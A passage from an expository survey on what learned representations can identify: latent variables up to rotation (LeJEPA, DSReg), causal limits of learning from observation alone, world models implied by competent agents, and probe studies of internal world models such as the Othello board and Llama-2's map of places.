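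The Gaussian is the one distribution for which linear ICA fails and the only one for which LeJEPA works. These results are compatible because the two theorems concern different ambiguities. Linear ICA starts from a linear mixture and tries to recover the original axes. LeJEPA starts from a nonlinear mixture and recovers a linear one, which leaves the rotation unknown. Rotating a representation changes neither the distances between pairs nor the Gaussian distribution, so LeJEPA cannot determine the angle. Correlations over time cannot determine it either, because every latent variable in this world loses its correlation with the past at the same rate.

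In one of their simulations, the scramble rotated each point about the origin by an angle that grew with its distance, winding the plane into a spiral. The scrambled points still had a perfect Gaussian distribution, so only the pairs contained evidence of the scramble. LeJEPA undid the scramble up to a rotation. With other scrambles of up to 2,048 latent variables, a linear function of the representation explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the true variables (an $R^2$ above 0.999). At 4,096 variables, the figure was 66% until they used larger batches of examples.

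Their test with a simulated two-jointed robot arm, in which the network saw only images of the arm, was less successful. $R^2$ reached 0.95 when the joint angles were Gaussian and changed at random, but never exceeded 0.5 on recordings of goal-directed movements. Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the non-Gaussian angles. In a separate simulation that varied only the shape of the distribution, recovery was best for the Gaussian. The robot arm test still shows that how someone collects data can matter as much as the system the data describe. Most video of people is closer to the goal-directed recordings, since people usually move with some purpose.

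Some latent variables cannot be Gaussian. Wind direction is circular, so 359° is next to 1°. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, extended the theorem to curved spaces and showed that the Gaussian is not unique there. For example, if the latent variables are spread evenly over a sphere, pushing the representations towards the same sphere also recovers the variables up to a rotation or reflection.

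The model recovers the world poorly when the target has the wrong shape. For a robot arm whose two joints turn in full circles, the Gaussian target gave an $R^2$ of 0.49. A target with the right doughnut shape gave 0.996 in five runs out of ten, but the other five got stuck and averaged about 0.60. The theorem only describes the best possible solution, and training may not find it. The developer also has to choose the shape before knowing the world. However, Nicollier and colleagues found that recovery was high only when both parts of the training objective came close to their ideal values, so a bad choice may at least be detectable during training.

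### From the right space to the right variables

A rotation is harmless for many purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner working in the rotated space finds the same plan, provided the cost function doesn't depend on the choice of axes, as when a robot has to find the shortest path to a goal. The proof doesn't cover the task in *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026), where a robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it moves both.

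Their method uses information about which parts of the observation each variable affects. Suppose the cup's position affects 300 pixels and the knife's affects 200 others, so the true variables have 500 effects in total. After any rotation that mixes the two, each new variable affects all 500 pixels, for a total of 1,000 effects. The method therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest effects. In practice, it estimates how strongly each pixel responds to each variable and minimises the total strength, which is easier to compute than a count.

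Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest effects recovers each variable up to its sign and label. The proof assumes that no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels, and that the effects of different variables do not cancel systematically. The sets may overlap, and one may even contain another, so the cup can still be recovered when a lamp lights the whole scene. The result would not apply if the lamp's brightness and the camera's exposure setting were both variables, because both affect every pixel.

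This is also consistent with the rotation example. The distribution of the latent variables still does not determine the angle, and the new information comes from how the observations depend on those variables. In that example both instruments responded to both temperature and wind, so the method could not have determined the angle. The theorem also starts from a representation that is already correct up to a linear mixture, so it depends on LeJEPA's assumptions. All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes.

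### What next-token prediction can identify

These theorems are about continuous quantities, whereas text consists of discrete symbols. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their result also covered discrete data, but later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that a similar result may hold for discrete data.

*All or None* (2024) recounts earlier proofs that if two language models give the same probabilities for every next token, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proofs require the models' output vectors to be diverse enough to span the whole representation space, and *All or None* relaxes this condition. But the proofs only compare the models with each other, so both could be wrong about the world in the same way.

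Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the representation to the source of the text. They assume that discrete latent concepts $c$, such as topic, sentiment or grammatical gender, generate both the context $x$ and the next token, and that the two are related only through these concepts. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. The model's vector for the context is then approximately

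$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

where $c_i$ runs over all combinations of concept values, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. In other words, the vector is a linear summary of how probable each combination is given the text.

The approximation becomes exact only if a context and its next token together determine the concepts. If a little uncertainty remains, the result also requires two limits on how much swapping one token for another changes the probabilities of the concepts. The output vectors must also be diverse, which is nearly always true. The assumption about concepts seems harder to defend. The next word of a half-finished quotation depends on the exact words before it, so "concepts" would have to include a good deal of wording.

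Even if every condition holds, the model recovers only what the text reveals, so a report that omits the temperature still leaves a range of possible temperatures. The matrix can also merge combinations of concepts, because thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations while the vector has perhaps several thousand entries.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families, using 27 pairs of words that differ in a single concept. They subtracted the vectors within each pair to get a direction for each concept, and trained a simple classifier for each concept on the same vectors. Each classifier lined up with its own direction and much less with the others, as the theorem predicts. But the directions and classifiers came from the same few word pairs, and people had chosen the concepts. The test shows that the models represent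 these concepts linearly, but not that the concepts are the variables that generated the text.

### Real text and video

Real recordings probably break most of these assumptions. The observations are incomplete, since a street camera sees one side of each car and a sentence leaves out most details. The latent variables are not independent, since snow both slows the traffic and empties the pavements. Some also change abruptly rather than drifting by small random steps, as when a car drives out of the frame or a film cuts to another scene. Klindt and colleagues argue that important variables are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a Gaussian distribution, but they concede that whether the real variables are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone".

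The theorems also assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the main results on auxiliary variables do not establish how many examples are enough.

Models trained on real data may still find the true variables. The theorems give conditions that guarantee success, but a model may succeed when those conditions don't hold because its inductive biases happen to suit the world. Small violations of the conditions may also do little damage. Klindt and colleagues prove that, in a Gaussian world, training that comes close to the ideal solution produces a representation close to a rotation of the true variables. They have no such guarantee for a world that is only roughly Gaussian.

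An analyst can still learn some things when the data do not determine which candidate is true. All the candidates give the same probabilities for further data of the same kind, so a forecaster need not choose between them. The analyst also knows whatever the candidates have in common. In the rotation example, $s_1^2+s_2^2$ is the same at every angle, so the analyst can tell that Tuesday's weather was unusual without knowing whether the temperature or the wind was responsible.

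The larger the remaining ambiguity, the more outside measurements are needed to resolve it. If only a rotation or reflection of two variables is unknown, accurate temperature and wind readings from two different days are normally enough to determine it. With a hundred variables, a hundred days would normally be enough. If the ambiguity includes every possible nonlinear scramble, no finite number of readings can remove it. A result like LeJEPA's has practical value because it replaces this kind of ambiguity with one that a few measurements could resolve. Without those measurements, two candidates that match on every frame of a video may still differ in which variable to change to move the cup without moving the knife.

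## Can a learner that only watches discover what causes what?

Freshly salted roads in Oslo may well have more crashes than unsalted ones, because the city spreads salt when it expects ice. A program trained on traffic records would be right to predict more crashes on salted roads, but wrong to advise against salting. Correlations in the records are enough for the prediction, but the advice depends on the effect of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside rather than observing the value it takes.

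### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions of this kind into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match the levels to seeing, doing and imagining:

| Level | Notation | A question about salt |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y\mid x)$ | How likely is a crash on a road that has salt on it? |
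| Intervention | $P(y\mid do(x))$ | How likely would a crash be if the city salted this road? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x\mid x',y')$ | A car crashed on this unsalted road. Would it have crashed if the city had salted it? |

Pearl used structural causal models to define the levels exactly. In these models, each variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and from chance influences outside the model. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. A counterfactual does the same but keeps every chance influence as it was on the day, such as the driver's tiredness and the patch of ice on the bend.

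Bareinboim and colleagues proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains that "almost never" means the exceptions have measure zero, so a causal model picked at random from the whole range would have no chance of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, so without assumptions about the causes, no distribution of observations determines the effects of every intervention.

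More data and computing power don't help, because the theorem already allows unlimited amounts of both. But the theorem covers every conceivable causal model, so a learner whose assumptions suit the actual world may still succeed. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright used the motto "no causes in, no causes out" to describe this need for causal assumptions.

### Two worlds with the same records

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives an example with a coin. In world A, someone tosses the coin out of the learner's sight and takes action 1 for heads or action 0 for tails. The outcome copies the action. In world B, the person acts the same way, but the outcome copies the coin and the action has no effect.

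| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Records with action 0 and outcome 0 | half | half |
| Records with action 1 and outcome 1 | half | half |
| Outcome 1 when someone forces action 1 | always | half the time |

A learner in either world can predict the outcome perfectly from the action, but even a billion records would give it no evidence about which world it is in. Forcing the action does provide evidence. A single outcome of 0 when the action is forced to 1 rules out world A. In world B, the chance that ten such trials all give outcome 1 is 1 in 1,024.

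The coin is a hidden common cause of the action and the outcome. In Oslo, the forecast of ice has the same role, since it leads the city to salt and the ice causes crashes. If the learner also has the forecast, it can compare salted and unsalted roads on equally icy days. But if the city salts every road whenever it expects ice, there are no unsalted roads to compare. Yu treats this as a separate failure because it occurs even without a hidden cause. Two worlds can have the same results for every action people have taken but different results for an action nobody has tried.

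Yu states three conditions under which records do reveal the effects of actions:

- Consistency: an action in the records led to the same outcome as it would if someone set it deliberately. This fails if the records are about rock salt and the city is about to switch to brine.
- Exchangeability: given what the learner can see, the choice of action carries no further information about how each action would turn out. The hidden coin violates this in world B.
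- Positivity: in every situation the learner has to judge, each action it considers sometimes occurs in the records.

If all three hold, then $P(Y\mid H,do(A))=P(Y\mid H,A)$, where $H$ is everything the learner has seen so far, and watching is enough. Records alone can show whether an action is missing but generally not whether there is a hidden cause, so someone has to know how the actions were chosen.

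### Counting what the records leave out

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures in bits how much information about interventions is missing from observations. One of the constructions amounts to a circuit in which a coin flip sets a main switch, 100 relays copy the switch, and each of 100 lamps lights only if the switch and all the relays wired to it are on. If no one intervenes, everything is on or everything is off, so one sentence describes the records completely. The records contain no information about which of the 10,000 possible wires between relays and lamps exist. If each wire is equally likely to be there or not, a learner with unlimited records has at most a $2^{-10{,}000}$ chance of getting the effects of all interventions right.

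Experiments are far more efficient. Holding one relay off shows which lamps depend on it, so 100 such experiments reveal the entire wiring if each is repeated often enough to measure its results exactly.

This is a worst case, since real variables rarely move in perfect step. Emadi shows that the missing information shrinks to a fixed number of bits, however many variables there are, if every combination of values sometimes occurs, the chance influences are independent, and the learner knows which variables directly affect which. Knowing the direct influences is itself causal knowledge, so the result is consistent with Cartwright's motto. With hidden common causes, the missing information can again grow in proportion to the number of variables, even if the learner knows how the visible ones are connected.

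Experiments also can't always show whether a treatment caused a particular patient's recovery. Suppose half of all headaches clear up within an hour, with or without a certain pill. This could be because the pill does nothing, or because half the patients recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. In either case, half of each group recovers in every trial. But if a patient took the pill and recovered, the pill caused the recovery only in the second case. Emadi builds systems from pairs of variables in which one bit per pair remains undetermined in this way after every possible experiment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that experiments do settle counterfactuals when chance plays no part.

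### What this means for learned world models

Developers train many robots on recordings of people doing tasks. Some of these systems predict the person's next action directly. Others, which Yu calls world-action models, first predict how the scene will look a moment later and then infer the action that goes with it. This second design looks more like planning, but Yu proves that with unlimited data and perfect training, both designs end up doing what the person would have done:

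$$\sum_y p(y\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,y)=p(a\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is what the robot has seen, $y$ the future scene and $a$ the action. The predicted future is the one the person's habits would bring about, so working backwards from it recovers those habits. The result assumes that both designs get the same information and that the robot samples faithfully from its predicted futures. Predicting the scene may still make learning faster in practice. To plan, the robot has to start with candidate actions, predict what would follow from each, and compare the results. Its predictions are reliable only if Yu's three conditions hold.

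A second example from Yu shows how much a learner can lose by only watching. The person in the recordings always takes a safe action worth ½. The other action is worth 1 in one world and 0 in another. If a learner takes the other action with probability $p$, it falls short of the best choice by $(1-p)/2$ in the first world and by $p/2$ in the second. Whatever $p$ is, the larger shortfall is at least ¼. A pure imitator has $p=0$ and can fall short by ½. A learner that tries the other action once knows which world it is in and can choose the best action from then on.

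Acting doesn't solve the problem if the learner always acts the same way. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, consider an agent that plans with a learned world model and scores $c$ points below the best possible. The loss could come from poor planning, errors in the model, or both. They construct worlds in which the agent's experience is identical, however many episodes it runs, while the number of points lost to poor planning ranges from 0 to $c$. Any estimate of that number from the episodes can be off by $c/2$ on average, which is no better than always guessing $c/2$. The model may even be accurate about everything the agent does, because the worlds can differ only in the results of actions it never takes.

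Zhu and colleagues tested this with 400 pairs of small simulated worlds, where the two worlds in each pair differed in one untried action. Their method attributed the failure correctly 50.25% of the time using the existing record, which is about chance. It was correct every time when it had evidence about the relevant action.

There are also conditions under which a log of someone else's actions is enough. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study systems in which the next state is

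$$s'=As+Ba+\text{noise}$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, and $A$ and $B$ are unknown matrices. If whoever produced the log always chose $a=Ks$, then $s'=(A+BK)s+\text{noise}$, and any other pair of matrices with the same $A+BK$ fits equally well. A model of a city that always spreads salt in strict proportion to the cold could credit the cold with whatever the salt does.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the actions vary enough in every direction for a given state, training in the style of LeJEPA recovers the state and the effects of the actions, up to a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that the state is Gaussian and that the observations lose no information about it. It also requires the parts of the state to be about equally predictable. For example, if 90% of the variance in the most predictable direction can be predicted from one step to the next, more than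 81% must be predictable in the least predictable direction.

A little variation is enough to satisfy the theorem, but a model can still be very wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose the amount of salt has a standard deviation of only 0.1 units among days with the same weather. A model that is off by 0.05 on typical days in the log could then be off by 0.5 about the effect of adding one unit. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that the model has the effect right, unless we also know how widely the actions varied.

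Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, show that actions can remove the rotation as well if they are varied enough. For $d$ latent variables, their theorem requires $2d+1$ actions whose effects on how the variables evolve differ enough, or 21 actions for ten variables. Like Zhang and colleagues, they assume that each observation reveals the full state and that the remaining noise is independent of the action, which rules out the hidden coin.

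### Learning from other people's experiments

The main reply to the pessimistic theorems is that people run experiments and write about them, so text records more than correlations. A medical paper reports what happened after researchers randomly assigned patients to take a pill. A programmer posts the line they changed and the error message that disappeared. A language model only observes these sentences, but they contain information about interventions. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem doesn't prevent a model from learning that information, just as it doesn't prevent a medical student from learning it from a textbook.

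A reader can learn what causes what from an experiment that someone else ran. In the coin example, one truthful page stating that someone forced action 1 and got outcome 0 would rule out world A. In noisier cases, the reader also needs to know how people chose the actions. "Patients who took the pill recovered faster" could reflect unrecorded differences in health between those who took it and those who didn't, but a report that a lottery decided who took it largely excludes that explanation.

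This reply covers only effects that someone has tested and described, which leaves out actions nobody has tried and failed experiments nobody wrote up. It also leaves out many local effects. A model may learn from papers how salt affects ice in general, but not whether salting a particular hill in Oslo tonight would send more traffic over it.

A learner can also pick up a method of experimenting from records. Suppose the records show technicians who each face an unfamiliar control panel, try every switch once, and then use the one that worked. The working switch varies from panel to panel, so a learner that imitates the technicians can predict their final choice only by using what happened when they tried each switch. Given a new panel, it would try the switches and use the results.

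Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this idea in 2023. Agents that had learned only by imitating an expert's experiments on simulated systems could discover and use causal links that were absent from their training data. Language models could also use experiments to find causal links after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

This is compatible with Yu's theorem. Yu's imitator did badly because the person it copied never tried the second action. If that person had tried it once and then kept whichever action gave the higher reward, the imitator would have learned to do the same and would have found out which world it was in. So a system that learned by watching can still discover new causes. But it learns about the new panel by pressing the switches, and it can't use this method on anything it can't change. The method may also fail where the recordings contain no suitable strategy,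 for example if a light comes on only when someone presses two switches together and the technicians only ever pressed one at a time.

### What an agent's success implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead ask what must be true of an agent that already succeeds. Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent can see the state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

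A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number $n$ is the goal's depth. An agent is competent, with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal up to that depth

$$P(\text{success})\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\times P(\text{success of the best possible agent})$$

This definition leaves out beliefs, planning and how the agent works inside. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can approximate the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$. They count this approximation as a world model in the stronger sense because it predicts the effects of actions.

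Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 35% of the time. The robot must choose between two goals: push the door 20 times and have it open at most $r$ times, or push it 20 times and have it open more than $r$ times. Each option begins with a different move, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. At $r=6$, "at most" has a 42% chance of success and "more than" has 58%, so a perfect robot picks "more than". At $r=7$, the chances are 60% and 40%, so it switches to "at most". The switch occurs at about the median number of openings, so 7 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.35. Repeating this for every state, action and result yields a model of the whole environment. The goals are artificial, but the proof needs only $n$ of them for each probability.

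For an imperfect agent, the switch may come too early or too late. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 50%, the bound for the sticky door is about 0.095. For an event with a probability of 1%, it is about 0.02, so the estimate could be zero. The theorem therefore allows a fairly capable agent to know nothing about rare accidents. It also gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need no model. An agent that has to open one of two doors on its next move only needs to know which door is more likely to open.

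In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the definition of competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The agents had learned from logs of random actions. A learner can discover the effects of actions by watching such logs, because no hidden cause influences both the choice of action and its outcome, and every action is eventually tried.

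### How far the theorem reaches

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the full state. With $n$ tries at an action whose true probability of success is $p$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

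For the sticky door, 100 tries and a failure rate of 10% give about 0.076. The failure rate must now be below 50%, because an agent that picks between the two options by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent reveals a model through much simpler goals that each offer a choice between only two sequences.

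An agent can be required to know a world it can't see because, as Cifuentes explains, the proof states the goals in terms of the real states, W, and not the agent's observations, X. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without noticing. After its first move it can act at random, since there is no time limit, and it only needs to know which option is likelier to succeed. If the goals are stated in terms of observations, an agent whose observations never change can be perfectly competent and know nothing about the states behind them. The agent in the extension has knowledge of hidden states because the definition of competence requires choices that depend on them, so the extension doesn't show that an agent can discover those states from its observations.

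More generally, the theorem assumes competence and doesn't explain how an agent could acquire it. In Yu's example with the untried action, no learner can use the records to choose well in both worlds. An agent that does choose well in whichever world it faces must have information that the records lacked. It might have tried the action, read a report by someone who had, or started with an assumption that happened to be right.

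The model also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. If an agent is trained in a simulator, its choices reveal the simulator's probabilities, including any the programmers got wrong. The language model that gave directions in Manhattan was nearly perfect until researchers closed some streets. Its failure doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes fixed probabilities and success at a much wider range of goals than ordinary trips. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent consults its model when it acts. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the result doesn't establish how the agent uses the information.

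Even a perfect agent may not know some causal facts. Suppose that snow and slow traffic appear in the same time step. To reach its goals, the agent needs to know how likely each combination of snow and traffic is after each action. Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities almost always fit either causal direction, so the agent need not know whether the snow slows the traffic or the traffic brings the snow. If the agent cannot close roads itself, it would need to know this to predict what happens when the police close one.

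## Do networks build an inner model of what their data describe?

An agent's choices can contain a model of its environment without showing whether the agent uses that model when it acts. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Their main tool is the probe, a simple function they train to read a chosen fact from those numbers.

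### A definition that experiments can test

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates its definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. An observation function $\alpha$, here the robot's camera, turns the state of the room into an image X. The network turns the image into activations Z, and the activations into motor commands Y. The proposed world model M is a floor plan that shows the robot's position.

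$$\begin{array}{ccccc} X & \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } & Z & \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } & Y\\ {\scriptstyle\alpha}\uparrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle g} & & \\ W & \xrightarrow{\ \varphi\ } & M & & \end{array}$$

Two routes lead from the room to the floor plan. A person with a tape measure can take the direct route, $\varphi$, and mark where the robot stands. The other route runs through the camera and the first part of the network, and ends with a probe $g$ that reads a position from the activations. The network contains the world model if both routes give the same answer for every state $w$ of the room:

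$$\varphi(w)=g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

In practice, researchers accept a good approximation. They also require $\varphi$ and $g$ to be simple. If $g$ could be any program, it might compute the robot's position from the raw image by itself, and researchers would learn nothing about the network from its success. Most researchers therefore allow only linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations. They usually count $\varphi$ as simple enough if a person can describe it.

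The definition concerns the current state of the world, so it covers the weaker kind of world model, which need not predict the effects of actions. It also concerns how a system works, not how well it performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say it has a model of the game.

Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from X. If the vacuum cleaner also received its coordinates from a beacon on the wall, for example, a probe would find the position in Z only because it was already in X. A world model counts as "emergent" only if no simple function can compute M from the output, since a network that must output the position has to represent it.

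The mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem about systems that change by fixed, smooth rules. If $n$ numbers describe such a system's state, then $2n+1$ successive readings from a single sensor usually contain a smooth, one-to-one copy of that state. For a pendulum, which has a position and a speed, five readings are enough. Since such readings can already contain the state, a network that seems to have reconstructed an unseen system from them may have done little more than pass on its input.

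A world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. If a robot's position were present only in activations that don't affect the motor commands, the model would not be causal. Alec Radford and colleagues tested for causality in 2017, using a network that predicted Amazon reviews one character at a time. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text.

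### An Othello board inside a network

The best-known test of these ideas used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves gives only the squares played, so working out a disc's colour requires tracking every flip up to that point.

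In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, and each square was represented by an arbitrary token. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

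They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, only a little better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7%. The same nonlinear probes got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network's activations, which suggests that their accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

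To test whether the model used this inner board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For positions that no legal game can reach, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for those positions, so this is strong evidence that it computes moves from a board.

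*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work after all if they are trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of the colours. They reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar accuracy of 99.5%. This encoding suits the task because the rule for a legal move, stated in these terms, is the same for both players. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't express that combination. Using the "mine" and "yours" encoding, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, and the predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors.

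A network's representation of the disc colours in Othello counts as learned, because no linear function of the move list gives the colours. Its representation of which squares are occupied doesn't count, because a square is occupied if it appears in the list or is one of the four central squares, which start full. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar results for chess, where linear probes recover the pieces and edits to the network's internal board change the moves it predicts.

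### Maps of places and dates

The list of moves in an Othello game determines the whole board. Ordinary text rarely determines so much, and nobody has a complete list of what it describes. Researchers therefore look in large language models for particular facts they can check, such as the locations of places.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran 39,585 place names through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. On held-out names, the probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variance (an $R^2$ of 0.91). For the same model, $R^2$ was 0.84 for the death years of historical figures but only 0.36 for the locations of places within New York City,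 presumably because few texts mention most of those places.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in this test. The activations might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn from its labelled examples where Norway is, and put every Norwegian town in the middle of it. The map would look good, but the geography would be in the probe, not the language model. They therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. The probes tended to place it in roughly the right direction from other countries, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the models encode coordinates of some kind, and described their findings as "basic ingredients" of a world model.

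A different objection, from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, is that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map, so the language models may not have had to learn much. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on the same data with static word vectors. This older technique gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it in a large collection of text, and no network processes the name. A second set of vectors had one entry per Wikipedia article, so different places with the same name had different vectors. The table covers the names that have such an entry.

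| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors for the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static vectors for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The static vectors predict location surprisingly well. For example, places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", while places further west were closer to the names of American universities. The comparison favours the Wikipedia vectors, which already specify which place a name refers to and come from the same source as the test data. Llama-2 is still much more precise. Its median error is roughly the distance from Oslo to Helsinki, while that of the Wikipedia vectors is about the distance from Oslo to Istanbul.

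Most of that advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Predicting the average position of each place's country gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96, which is better than Llama-2's. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones. However, the correlation rose to 0.55 when Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country and trained a new probe on what remained. The model therefore encodes some geography within countries. For every representation, when the probes were trained without examples from a continent, their predictions there were worse than guessing the average location.

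Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts contain maps in the first place. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. Simple word vectors come from the main patterns (the leading eigenvectors) of a table whose entries are approximately

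$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

Suppose that for the names of two months, this number depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The row for February is then the row for January shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, and the two slowest waves give month $m$ the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

up to a scale factor, which places the months on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues found this circle both in simple word vectors and in large language models. The same reasoning gives a curved timeline for years and a map for places. The circle even survived when they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together. Their explanation is that a latent variable, the time of year, affects many other words too. A word like "snow" occurs near both "January" and "February", so it still connects them.

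Word statistics and a map of the world are therefore compatible explanations. The word counts have this pattern because the world does, and a network that compresses them will pick up some of it. Whether Llama-2's map counts as learned depends on whether X is a single name or all the training texts, since the name "Oslo" contains no coordinates but the texts together contain a rough map.

But a text can also contain a map of a fictional place. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study in which Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth.

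### Probabilities over hidden states

When data leave something out, the best prediction depends on how likely each hidden possibility is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether networks compute these probabilities.

One example is a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. Someone who begins reading partway through sees the digits but not which of the three steps comes next. The "belief state" is the probability that each step is next, given the digits seen so far.

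| Digits so far | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Take the second row. The fixed-0 step never prints a 1, the fixed-1 step always does, and the random step does half the time. If the reader sees a 1, it came from the fixed-1 step with probability 2/3 and from the random step with probability 1/3. The process then moves on by one step, which gives the numbers in the table. In general, if $\eta$ is the row of probabilities before the reader sees symbol $x$, the new row is

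$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Here each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process prints $x$ and moves from one given state to another, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The last two rows have the same chance that the next digit is 1 but different belief states. The digit after next is certain to be 0 after "0, 1", but has a 75% chance of being 1 after "1, 0". A system that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose information that it needs one step later. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can go back to the earlier digits, so it is less obvious that it has to keep the two belief states distinct.

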